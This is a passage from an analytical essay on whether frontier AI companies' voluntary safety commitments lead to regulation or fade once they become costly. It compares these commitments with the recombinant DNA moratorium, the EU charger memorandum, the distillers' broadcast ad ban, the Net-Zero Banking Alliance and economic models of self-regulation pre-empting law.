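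The gap between 18% and 54% is evidence against a strong race to the top, because every one of those better practices was already public and another company had already promised it. The gap was widest in governance, such as who makes decisions and who audits them, even though companies could have borrowed these practices from older industries without any new science. However, most of the frameworks were less than a year old, and the scores measure what companies had written down, which may differ from what they did.

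Zhu traced individual commitments through twelve later revisions at seven companies and found 230 that companies had weakened, removed or moved to another document and 76 that they had strengthened. Companies also added 173 commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. Some of these additions may be valuable, but in a race to the top, companies should not weaken, remove or move three times as many commitments as they strengthen.

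Anthropic's evidence for imitation could also have another explanation. Companies that expect regulation have a reason to publish frameworks even if they ignore each other, because publishing can help them show officials that they are responsible, prepare for duties they think are coming, and influence those duties. The seven companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 had already agreed to a text meant to last until regulation replaced it. The British government then asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November. METR had also been consulting with several parties about such policies, and companies that take the same advice tend to write similar documents.

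The dates fit companies responding to government better than companies imitating each other. Seven companies published frameworks within days of the February 2025 deadline, and then the spread stopped. If each new framework had made the next more likely, adoption should have sped up during 2024 and continued after the deadline, when more companies than ever had one. Magic is more likely to have imitated others, because it was not one of the original Seoul signatories and published seven months before the deadline.

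Early adopters may still have influenced the others through governments. Three companies had published frameworks by the time officials announced the Seoul commitments, which called for much the same contents as those frameworks. Officials probably could not have persuaded companies to agree to such a detailed request if none had already tried the idea. On this reading, Anthropic's policy helped spread the practice, but most of the later companies acted because governments had asked them to.

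### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

The best-known case of scientists restricting their own work ahead of government began with a single experiment. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to join DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. He could then have put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed that step. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had developed a fairly simple way to move genes into bacteria, so many laboratories would soon be able to do similar work. Scientists who heard about the method at a conference that June voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, and the academy asked Berg to lead a committee.

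In a letter published in the journal *Science* on 26 July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to put off two types of experiment. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other was linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. The pause thus had a planned end, and the scientists had named the public body that should take over from them.

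The NIH created its committee in October 1974. From 24 to 27 February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger, but that some experiments would still have to wait. The precautions included sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The NIH committee began work as soon as the meeting ended. The NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976, 23 months after the letter. The guidelines defined four levels of physical containment and prohibited the experiments that seemed most dangerous.

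By most accounts, laboratories respected the moratorium. Guidelines then replaced it, and an institution that broke them could lose its NIH funding. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco used carrier DNA before the NIH had certified it. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with approved carrier DNA.

The guidelines never became a general law. They did not bind companies that took no NIH money, and the NIH later offered those companies only a voluntary scheme. Members of Congress introduced several bills in 1977 to cover everyone, but many scientists lobbied against them and none passed. The NIH began to relax the guidelines in late 1978, as the feared accidents did not happen, but a much-amended version still applies.

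This is good evidence that a voluntary pause can lead quickly to official rules. But the scientists gave up little, since they put off a limited set of experiments for seven months and few of them had products to sell. They also shared a funder that could make following the guidelines a condition of funding. AI companies raise most of their money from investors and customers, and no agency has comparable influence over all of them.

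### The European phone charger

The second case involves companies, and the promise took much longer to become law. In 2009 phones sold in Europe used about 30 types of charger, which inconvenienced customers and produced a lot of waste. The European Commission threatened to legislate unless manufacturers agreed on a standard. On 29 June 2009 ten companies, including Apple, Nokia and Samsung, signed a memorandum promising to make most new phones chargeable through a micro-USB plug. Four others joined later. A company could keep its own socket if it offered an adapter, which mattered most to Apple.

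Europe's standards bodies published the technical specification in December 2010, and compatible phones went on sale in 2011. The Commission later counted three main types of charger, down from 30. But in September 2012 Apple introduced its own new connector, Lightning. The memorandum was due to expire at the end of 2012. Some of the signatories extended it by letter, and the last extension expired in 2014.

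That same year, the EU passed a directive on radio equipment that allowed the Commission to require common chargers. The Commission instead sought another voluntary agreement. Seven companies offered one in 2018, but it would still have let them use their own connectors, and the Commission found it inadequate. By then about a fifth of the phones sold in the EU came with a Lightning charger. In January 2020 the European Parliament voted 582 to 40 to call for binding rules. The Commission proposed them in September 2021, and the EU adopted them in November 2022. Since 28 December 2024, new phones and many other portable devices that charge by cable have needed a USB-C socket to be sold in the EU. Laptops followed in April 2026.

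The memorandum had some of the effects that supporters of voluntary commitments expect. It showed that a common charger was practical, and afterwards most manufacturers had little reason to resist a law. It also revealed which company would hold out. Waiting had a technical benefit too. A law passed in 2009 might have tied manufacturers to micro-USB, and USB-C, which is better, did not appear until 2014.

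On the other hand, more than thirteen years passed between the memorandum and the directive, and no agreement was in force for the last eight of them. The companies had made their original promise because the Commission threatened to legislate. The Commission might have legislated sooner if it had not kept hoping for another agreement. A delay that long would matter much more for AI, which changes quickly, than it did for chargers.

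### The cases people forget

People remember Asilomar partly because it succeeded. To estimate how often voluntary restraint leads to rules, a researcher would need a list of promises chosen without regard to how they turned out, including forgotten ones. Supporters of safety frameworks have not produced such a list. Two or three successes cannot show whether the usual outcome is a law, continued voluntary practice or nothing.

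A later attempt to repeat Asilomar went less well. In 2015 Berg and David Baltimore, who had both signed the 1974 letter, joined other scientists in discouraging the use of gene editing to produce children with heritable changes. That December, the organisers of an international summit in Washington concluded that it would be irresponsible to go ahead until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sent him to prison the next year, and China later responded to the breach by making such work a specific crime. The summit statement did not stop He, though it may have helped make the condemnation swift and nearly unanimous.

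Wildeford's aviation example is also less clear than it looks. The Air Commerce Act put the US government in charge of licensing pilots and certifying aircraft in 1926, when American passenger airlines had barely started. Much of the industry had asked for the law because it wanted the public to trust flying. Airlines' own practices did influence later federal rules, but by then the government was already regulating the airlines. Wildeford himself doubted that there would be time for AI to follow the same sequence, since aviation had decades to develop its standards. He also recalled that Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law in response to a disaster, the 1911 collapse of the Austin Dam, which killed 78 people.

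### Tracing the wording of the law

Supporters can reply without comparing AI to other industries, because the wording of later AI rules can be traced to earlier private documents. California passed SB 53, its law on frontier AI, in September 2025. *California SB 53* (2025) states in its opening findings that the major developers "have already voluntarily established" the publication of frameworks "as an industry best practice", but that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough. This is very close to the point in Wildeford's sequence at which lawmakers make a best practice compulsory.

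The drafting history also supports this view. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that the drafters replaced "safety and security protocols" with "frontier AI frameworks", which is closer to the companies' own language. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the result as a change from a "patchwork of self-regulation" to a statutory system. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the code that accompanies the EU's AI Act, Siméon Campos listed several companies' names for their policies and explained that the code calls them "safety and security frameworks".

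The wording of these laws is strong evidence that private commitments shaped their form. Legislators required companies to write a type of document that had not existed before September 2023, and one legislature cited the existing practice as part of its reason. The laws also arrived about as early as Karnofsky had hoped. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, sixteen months after the primer and before the formal standards and outside audits that were supposed to come first.

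The text of SB 53 is much weaker evidence that the commitments made legislation more likely. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had already tried to regulate frontier models with a broader bill, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, whose report became the basis for SB 53. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, when only Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks, so some of the demand for a law existed before the practice had spread. Without the frameworks, California might have passed a different law, a stricter one, or none, and the text of SB 53 doesn't show which.

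Anthropic was the only frontier developer the committee named as a supporter of SB 53, though several of the twelve might have backed the bill if following a framework made companies favour a law that bound their competitors too. The committee also listed several technology trade groups that opposed the bill or wanted changes. The drafters had meanwhile narrowed it to meet objections, for instance by dropping independent audits. The law that passed required companies to publish a framework but let each choose its own thresholds, and it did not make the pause pledge a general duty.

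## The view that commitments fade once they cost something

Sceptics expect a company to keep a voluntary promise only while it costs little money. If keeping the promise would mean turning down a large contract, and nobody can penalise the company for breaking its word, the company only has to weigh the contract against some bad publicity. Sceptics think it will usually take the contract.

A promise can also become harder to keep after a company has made it. A competitor that never made the promise may start taking its customers, or investors may ask why it is refusing revenue. A new government may want to buy something the company has promised not to sell, or may view the promise with suspicion. The company also doesn't have to break its promise openly. Wang and colleagues point out that without penalties or monitoring, a company can carry out only part of what it promised, or do so in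 ways that outsiders can't verify.

If this view is right, companies should comply most where compliance pays, and promises should end soon after their price goes up.

### What the signatories did after 2023

Wang and colleagues split the eight White House promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording the companies had signed. One indicator, for example, is whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, meaning staff who might steal or leak a model. Two of the researchers separately judged all sixteen companies on every indicator, counting only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 judgements, and the whole group discussed the rest. Scores averaged 52%, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

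Companies did best on things that suited them anyway. All sixteen described what their models can do, which is also a form of advertising. All sixteen had joined a forum for sharing information, because membership of a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute was enough to qualify. But only OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements that let the institute examine their models directly, and only those two had tested for every kind of risk on the White House list. Anthropic alone disclosed an insider-threat programme. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, which is expensive and which customers seldom see, and this explains the low average of 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but with eleven zeros and no score above two-thirds, the average cannot be higher than 21%.)

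Cost does not explain every unmet commitment, however. Eight companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report faults, though such rewards are fairly cheap. No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI, though doing so would have done little harm to profits. Some companies may have paid little attention to promises that nobody was checking.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company can score zero and still be keeping its promise. Of the eight promises, only the one on safety reports required companies to publish anything about their conduct. Even on weight security, where some secrecy is useful, at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose more. Some high scores are also misleading. The average for watermarking was 92%, partly because companies that make no images or sound passed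 automatically.

The scores describe the companies at a single date, so they can't show whether compliance fell after the signing, as the sceptics argue, or rose. Wang and colleagues also scored only companies that had signed, so the results can't show how much of the good conduct was due to the promises.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. The two extra months can hardly explain the gap, since both groups had more than fifteen months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the first group's business better. Officials had negotiated them with developers of the most capable models, and some later signatories develop few models of their own. Inflection signed in July 2023 but scored 37%, the same as several September signatories, which suggests that the kind of company mattered more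 than the signing date. The other six early signatories had the six highest scores, and all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on carrying out such commitments. Apple signed last and had only five months before the cut-off, so its 13% is weaker evidence of neglect.

### Grades that fell between 2025 and 2026

A newer assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), does follow companies over time. In the report, published in July, seven reviewers graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators gathered up to 3 June. Each reviewer graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+.

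| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F |

Four of the eight companies in both editions received a lower grade than before, and one received a higher grade. This may be partly because the institute added indicators on serious incidents and military use, and one reviewer was new. Many of the indicators also have nothing to do with earlier promises, so a company can get a poor grade without breaking any, as Mistral might if it never promised much.

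The index's written findings, which are more directly relevant, include the statement that "even industry leaders in safety practices are retreating from prior commitments". The main example is the pause pledge, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped, some by making it depend on what competitors do. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the reviewers, wrote in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute that companies now planned to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Yet the same four companies, along with xAI, had published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. The four were adding to their documents while loosening one of the clauses that would be hardest to keep, much as sceptics would predict.

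The institute is not neutral, since it campaigns for slower AI development. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. One of the index's indicators is whether a company has endorsed a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. The reviewers set the grades independently, but the institute chose the reviewers and indicators and collected the evidence. Its account of what companies deleted is fairly easy to check against the documents, while the grades depend much more on judgement.

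### Bans on military use

Promises not to serve military customers are a better test of the sceptics' view, because a company that keeps one gives up revenue. Google made the best-known such promise in 2018. After protests, it did not renew its Pentagon contract for Project Maven, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). Google then published a list of AI applications it would not "design or deploy", including weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. It said it would still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

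OpenAI was the first of the large developers to relax its rules. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policies prohibited both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept (2024) noticed that week that the company had deleted the ban on military use. OpenAI's changelog entry for that date, in its *Usage policies* (2025), describes the update as making the policies "clearer" and giving "more service-specific guidance", but does not mention that the ban was removed.

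Meta kept its ban on military use of its AI models but made an exception to it. Its rules for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, prohibited uses related to the military, warfare and espionage, as NDTV reported. In November 2024 the company's president of global affairs announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) that US agencies and contractors working on national security could use Llama. He said this would help the United States in a "global race for AI leadership". Meta also gave access to similar agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Around the same time, Anthropic began offering its Claude models to US intelligence and defence agencies through government contractors, according to the newsletter article *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*.

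Google changed its principles on 4 February 2025. *Responsible AI*, its post announcing the change, cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and set out three general principles. The new version dropped the wording on weapons and surveillance (Fortune, 2025). Google would now assess each project by whether its benefits "substantially outweigh" its risks. The 2018 version had applied the same test to technologies likely to cause overall harm, but it had ruled out weapons regardless of their benefits.

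In the same post, Google announced an expanded safety framework for its most capable models, adding recommendations on preventing theft and a section on AI systems that might deliberately undermine human control. Google strengthened one voluntary commitment on the same day that it abandoned another.

All four companies made their changes within thirteen months. None cited another's decision as a reason, and they may have been responding separately to growing government interest in buying AI. Each change probably also made the next one less embarrassing.

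Anthropic later kept a narrower promise at considerable expense. The Future of Life Institute reports that the company refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. Sceptics would not have predicted this. But Anthropic's limits still allow much military use. When journalists pressed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about the company's possible role in an attack that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the system had been used. He also maintained that such a use would not cross the company's red lines, because a human had kept the final decision.

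### The distillers who stayed off the air

American distillers kept a voluntary promise for much longer than any AI company has existed. No federal law stopped them from advertising whisky or gin on the radio, but in 1936 they agreed not to. Brewers and winemakers made no such promise. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads*, a spokeswoman for the distillers' trade association, the Distilled Spirits Council, explained that the ban was a peace offering from an industry still politically vulnerable only a few years after Prohibition. The distillers extended the ban to television in 1948 on the grounds that television was "radio with pictures".

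Thomas Hemphill, who favoured self-regulation, described in the magazine Regulation (1998) how the ban came to seem expensive. Sales of spirits fell from about 200 million cases in 1979 to 135 million in 1996. Between 1970 and 1995 the distillers' share of the alcohol market dropped from 44% to 29%, while beer's share rose from 45% to 59%. Brewers spent $626 million on television advertising in 1995. Drinkers were also becoming more health-conscious and more worried about drink-driving laws, so the ban was only one possible cause of the decline. But it was a handicap the distillers could remove without anyone's permission.

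In the autumn of 1995, executives at Seagram, one of the largest distillers, wrote a 27-page memorandum on how to start advertising liquor on the air. They decided to move gradually, through cable channels and local stations, without a public announcement. In March 1996 Seagram showed a whisky commercial during a horse-riding event on a cable sports network. In June it began a month of commercials on a local station in Corpus Christi, Texas. The station's owner had tested the community's reaction years earlier by running liquor advertisements during a Baptist convention. Fewer than 20 people called, and most of them just thought the advertisements were illegal.

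Allied Domecq broke the ban before Seagram did. According to the Roanoke Times' *Distillers End TV Ad Taboo in High Spirits* (1996), it had been advertising a brandy on Spanish-language channels for five years. Most other distillers had kept their promise during that time, so a breach did not by itself end the arrangement. Seagram was a more important competitor, and it advertised a leading brand to a general audience.

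The reaction was much stronger this time. President Clinton criticised Seagram in a radio address, and Congressman Joseph Kennedy announced a bill to write the ban into law. Two other distillers soon began planning their own advertisements. On 7 November 1996, only five months after the first commercial in Corpus Christi, the council's policy board voted unanimously to end the ban. The board represented about 90% of the spirits sold in the country. The council's president told reporters that the ban had put distillers at a competitive disadvantage, according to the Roanoke Times' *Liquor Makers Repeal Ad Ban* (1996).

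The threat that the government would impose the same rule by law was also weakening as the distillers gave up their promise. In May 1996 the Supreme Court ruled against Rhode Island's restrictions on advertising liquor prices, and Hemphill thought that a complete ban on broadcast liquor commercials would probably not survive in court after that. In July 1997 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, split two to two on whether even to investigate the matter.

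The main television networks had their own voluntary ban on liquor advertisements, so their viewers noticed little change at first. NBC broke the ban in December 2001 by accepting advertisements from Smirnoff vodka, but reversed its decision three months later under criticism from the medical profession and threats of congressional hearings, according to The News Media & The Law's *NBC halts liquor ad plan* (2002). The networks had a commercial reason to be cautious, because they could lose their income from beer advertisements if Congress turned against alcohol advertising in general. CBS eventually showed a vodka commercial during the Grammy Awards, according to Live Science's *Study Suggests Alcohol Ads Target Teens*.

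Cable channels changed much faster. The Center on Alcohol Marketing and Youth's *Still Growing After All These Years* (2006) counted 1,973 advertisements for spirits on cable in 2001 and 46,854 in 2005.

### The banks that promised net zero

The UN-backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021 and lasted four and a half years. Its members agreed to limit their lending to polluting industries so that the companies they financed would produce close to zero net greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. At its peak in 2024, the alliance had more than 140 members, which held over 40% of the world's banking assets.

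David Levy and Rami Kaplan, who study how businesses respond to climate change, interviewed more than 80 people at financial institutions, activist groups and oil and gas companies. In Currency's *Banks retreat from climate change commitments* (2025), they wrote that most financial institutions had joined climate alliances because of pressure from peers, investors, activists and regulators, rather than fear of losing money to climate change. Many also expected the economy to move away from fossil fuels anyway.

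Membership then became a greater burden. The alliance adopted stricter standards, and clients complained about the information they had to provide. Oil and gas became more profitable after Russia invaded Ukraine, and when European banks sharply reduced their lending to the industry, other lenders took the business. Even the benefit to a bank's reputation began to disappear, because activists accused members of hypocrisy for continuing to finance fossil fuels.

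American politics was the immediate trigger. Republican politicians, many of them state attorneys general, had warned that membership could breach antitrust law, which forbids competitors to act together in ways that restrict trade. The pressure increased when Donald Trump won the presidential election in November 2024. Goldman Sachs left on 6 December, and Wells Fargo, Citi, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley soon followed, according to BusinessWorld's *Exodus by big Wall Street banks from top climate group worries advocates*. JPMorgan left on 7 January 2025, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Quits Climate Finance Group, Following Citi, BofA* (2025). The six largest American banks had all left within 32 days, before Trump took office. Canada's six largest banks left before the end of January.

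In April 2025 the alliance tried to keep its remaining members by no longer requiring them to aim strictly at limiting global warming to 1.5°C. HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left over the summer. On 27 August the Net-Zero Banking Alliance (2025) paused its activities and asked its members to vote on replacing the membership organization with a source of guidance. They agreed, and the alliance closed on 3 October. ESG Dive (2025) reported that the guidance stayed online, in a new version that no longer mentioned the alliance or its signatories. Banks can follow this guidance without making any commitment to the alliance.

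Levy and Kaplan thought the banks "didn't need much of a push". Continuing profits from fossil fuels could explain why American banks left and why British and Swiss banks left months later. Politics in Washington is a likely reason for the timing of the American exits, but it does not so easily explain the later ones.

Most members may never have given up much to keep their promise. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques Ibanez, 2024) compared banks that had made net-zero commitments with banks that had not. It found no evidence that the committed banks financed more renewable energy or lent less to the industries they had targeted. Companies that borrowed from them were no more likely to cut their emissions. The estimates were precise enough to rule out even moderate effects. An earlier version, which used bank lending records from 19 European countries, also found that a bank's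 rating for environmental and social responsibility rose when it made a commitment. Banks apparently got this credit at once and left before they had to bear most of the cost.

The distillers and the banks both quickly followed their first large defector, but probably for different reasons. A distiller that stayed off the air risked losing sales to Seagram. Goldman Sachs's departure from the alliance did not take customers from the banks that stayed, but it made them more conspicuous targets for the politicians attacking the alliance. By early January JPMorgan was the only large American bank still in it. The AI companies could face either problem, since they compete for the same customers and depend on the goodwill of the same government.

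### Whether a promise that ends has failed

Defenders of voluntary commitments can reply that the distillers' ban was a success. It kept nearly all spirits advertising off American television for 48 years, and the Los Angeles Times (1998) noted that it did so without any regulation. A law could hardly have achieved much more. AI commitments may not need to last nearly as long. If their purpose is to cover the years until governments legislate, as the White House text of 2023 implied, a promise that lapses after five years could still fulfill it.

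That defence works only if the promise lasts until the law is passed. The distillers' ban took decades to become expensive because their product and their competitors changed slowly. An AI company's if-then commitments require more expensive safeguards as its models improve, which now happens every few months. Google withdrew its promise on weapons after less than seven years, when no comparable law had replaced it.

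The sceptics' examples, like the supporters', are a biased sample, because companies that quietly keep a promise don't make the news.

Another reply is that a company that does half of what it promised may still be doing more than it would have done without the promise. Testing this requires a comparison with similar companies that made no promise. The brewers are a rough comparison for the distillers. They sold alcohol to many of the same people, had made no promise, and spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on television, so the ban clearly changed the distillers' behavior. Sastry and colleagues made a much more careful comparison for the banks and found no difference.

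Nobody has made such a comparison for the White House commitments. It would be difficult because most of the leading American developers signed, and the highest scorers may have been the most careful companies before they signed. As a partial remedy, Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did to fulfil it and what they changed because of it.

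## The view that voluntary measures hold off stronger rules

Some critics worry more about the promises companies keep than the ones they break, because even a modest pledge can forestall a stricter law. A company can therefore gain from a pledge even after paying for everything it promised.

### When a pledge pays for itself

Suppose a law would cost an industry 100 and has a 50% chance of passing, so its expected cost is 50. If a pledge would cost 20 and lower the law's chance of passing to 20%, the industry's expected cost would be 20 for the pledge plus 20 for the law, or 40 in total. The pledge would save the industry 10 on average, even if customers gave it no credit.

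Suppose also that the law is worth 100 to the public. Without the pledge, the public's expected gain is 50. With the pledge, the public has a 20% chance of getting the law and an 80% chance of getting only the pledge. If the pledge is worth 30, the expected gain falls to 20 + 24 = 44. If it is worth 45, the expected gain rises to 20 + 36 = 56.

| | Industry's expected cost | Public's expected gain |
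|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 50 | 50 |
| Pledge worth 30 to the public | 40 | 44 |
| Pledge worth 45 to the public | 40 | 56 |
| Pledge worth 45, but with an even chance that companies abandon it before spending anything | 30 | 38 |

In general, let *p* be the law's chance of passing without the pledge and *q* its chance with the pledge. Let *B* be the law's value to the public, and *v* the pledge's value if no law passes. The pledge changes the public's expected gain by (1 − *q*)*v* − (*p* − *q*)*B*. The first term is the expected benefit from the pledge, and the second is the expected loss from making the law less likely. With the numbers above, the two terms are equal when *v* is 37.5.

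The industry, by contrast, saves money with any pledge that costs it less than 30, because the pledge lowers its expected cost from the law by 30. It therefore has as much reason to offer a pledge worth 30 to the public as one worth 45.

The law's chance of passing without the pledge also matters heavily. If that chance was only 10% and the pledge removed it entirely, the public would give up an expected value of 10 and get a pledge worth 30. Paul Christiano's defence of responsible scaling policies relied on a similar judgement, since he thought the likely alternative was less action.

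The last row of the table connects forestalling with the sceptics' argument. A pledge worth 45 helps the public if companies keep it, but harms the public if there is an even chance that they will abandon it once the bill has failed. The industry does better in that case, because it gets the political benefit and halves the pledge's expected cost.

### Why the public might accept less than a law

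The example assumes that a pledge makes the law less likely. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) explain why it would in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. In their model, companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see the cuts and decide whether to campaign for stricter rules. If they campaign, both sides lobby and the government sets a rule. The companies then compete in the market.

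Campaigning for a pollution law is expensive because people have to learn how the pollution affects them, find others who care and agree on what to ask for. As a simplified example, if a law is worth 100 to consumers and a campaign would cost them 30, they can expect to gain 70 by campaigning. Companies can therefore prevent the campaign by making voluntary cuts worth just over 70 to consumers. The companies then pay for weaker measures than the law would have required, and they save on lobbying.

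How much companies offer depends on how much it costs consumers to organise. If the cost is so high that consumers would never campaign, companies offer nothing. As it falls, companies have to offer more. Eventually they may find it cheaper to fight the law than to prevent the campaign, and may stop regulating themselves altogether. Maxwell and colleagues concluded that governments can sometimes do harm by subsidising consumer groups' lobbying.

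They also found that if companies forestall a campaign by making voluntary cuts, consumers usually end up better off than if the companies had made no cuts and consumers had fought for a law. If consumers campaigned after voluntary cuts, the government would add less regulation, but the total reduction in pollution would be larger and consumers would spend less on lobbying. If they still choose not to campaign, the outcome without a campaign must be at least as good for them. The result requires that lobbying by one side does not greatly change how effective the other side's lobbying is. It also compares voluntary cuts only with what politics would have delivered, which in the model is less than the ideal amount of regulation.

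Maxwell and colleagues tested whether the threat of regulation produces voluntary action by studying 17 toxic chemicals whose release the US government did not regulate. Total releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. States with higher per-capita membership in two large conservation groups had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped by the main polluting industries. This fits the idea that the threat of regulation leads companies to act voluntarily. But companies had also begun publicly reporting their toxic releases under a federal law, and some may have cut them to avoid embarrassment or reassure investors.

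The reassuring result about consumers depends on two assumptions that fit AI commitments badly. One is that companies can't reverse their voluntary cuts. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that a company might bind itself by building the cuts into its production technology, or by selling a conservation group the right to decide how it harvests timber. An AI company can usually edit its safety framework after a bill has failed and campaigners have turned to other issues. The other assumption is that consumers know how much the voluntary measure is worth to them. Few people could judge the value of a threshold for biological risk, and companies keep some of the relevant test results private.

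Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, added time and boycotts to the analysis. In their model, self-regulation saves the government administrative costs but causes delay. A regulator who would rather not write and enforce a rule has a reason to wait and see whether the company acts on its own, and the company can put off acting for as long as it thinks the regulator will wait.

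When no regulator is active, a company regulates itself to prevent or end a boycott, so activists gain from being able to pressure it directly. When a regulator is active, the company regulates itself to avoid a public rule, which leaves activists worse off and the company better off than if activists could act only through the government. A campaign for voluntary AI safeguards could therefore be sensible in a country whose government does not intend to legislate, but a mistake in one that is drafting a strict law.

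### How people respond to a pledge

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether pledges reduce the demand for laws. They ran survey experiments with voters, activists and government officials, all of whom can press for environmental rules.

The researchers recruited the activists through the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, and through an online petition. The Audubon Society emailed a random sample of its members, donors and subscribers to political alerts, and 2,374 completed the survey in late 2013. The researchers co-sponsored the petition, which urged Congress to act on climate change, and later emailed 10,710 of its signers, of whom 1,722 clicked through. They also surveyed a sample of the American public and two samples of officials.

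The surveys covered six issues, and the *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018) gives the wording. On plastic packaging, for example, respondents read a short argument for and against a government ban on plastic food and drink containers, then said whether they supported it. Next, they imagined that every manufacturer had voluntarily agreed to use at least 70% recycled plastic (the "deep" version of the programme) or at least 30% (the "shallow" version), and answered the question about the ban again. In another scenario, only half the manufacturers took part.

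The number of companies taking part had a larger effect than what they promised. In simulations that Malhotra (2019) based on the results, supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, 16% when the whole industry adopted a shallow programme, and 4% when it adopted a deep one. Companies could therefore get most of the political benefit from a weak promise, as long as they all made it. The percentages are shares of simulated political contests, so the fall from 68% to 16% doesn't mean that 52% of respondents changed their minds.

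Voluntary programmes reduced demand for laws much less when only some companies joined. In an earlier version of the paper, Malhotra and colleagues (2017) reported that pledges had this effect "only when nearly all companies" in an industry took part. In the published version, they made the slightly more cautious claim that the effect was strongest when every company joined.

These results make the model's reassuring conclusion harder to accept. Maxwell and colleagues assumed that people give up a campaign only when the voluntary measure is good enough to justify it. But the respondents were nearly as willing to give up a law for a shallow programme as for a deep one. If the public behaves the same way, an industry has little political reason to offer the better programme.

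The experiments probably overstate how well a real pledge would hold off stronger rules. Respondents imagined that companies had agreed to the programme, and nobody told them that companies might break their word or that campaigners considered the promise inadequate. Public debate would usually include both arguments. Respondents also had nothing at stake in their answers, while experienced activists or officials may have professional reasons to keep pressing for a law.

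### When a company's example helps a law

A voluntary measure can also increase support for legislation. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, ran two studies of practices such as sustainable forestry and keeping hens without cages. They tested whether a company's action would persuade people that the private sector was already dealing with the problem and a law was unnecessary, or would draw attention to the problem and persuade them that it needed regulation. They found that an announcement by companies could increase support for a law, and that the effect differed with political orientation.

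The two teams asked about different kinds of law. In Dana and Nadler's studies, the law would require the same practice that companies had already adopted. If a large restaurant chain stops buying eggs from caged hens, its decision weakens the claim that nobody could afford the change. The chain may also seem more believable about the cost than an animal welfare group would.

Malhotra and colleagues tested laws that went well beyond the voluntary programmes. Companies offered to avoid fishing in 20% or 40% of the waters where bluefin tuna live, while the law would ban the sale of the fish. They offered to label genetically modified food, which the law would ban. For cars, they pledged 40 or 50 miles per gallon, while the law would require 60. Such a pledge makes the problem seem smaller, but it doesn't show that the stricter law is practical.

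The number of companies taking part may also explain some of the difference. The American Bar Foundation's *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility*, which describes Dana and Nadler's project, uses individual companies as examples: McDonald's and a major energy company. When only one company acts, its competitors can continue as before, so people still have a reason to want a law. A law may seem to add nothing once the whole industry has changed. This fits the weak effect that Malhotra and colleagues found when only half the companies joined.

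The studies suggest that safety frameworks would increase support for a law requiring every developer to publish one, and reduce support for a much stricter law, such as one requiring a government licence to train a model. However, the experiments were about food, fish and cars, and most people know much less about safety frameworks than about everyday products such as eggs.

### German industry's climate declaration

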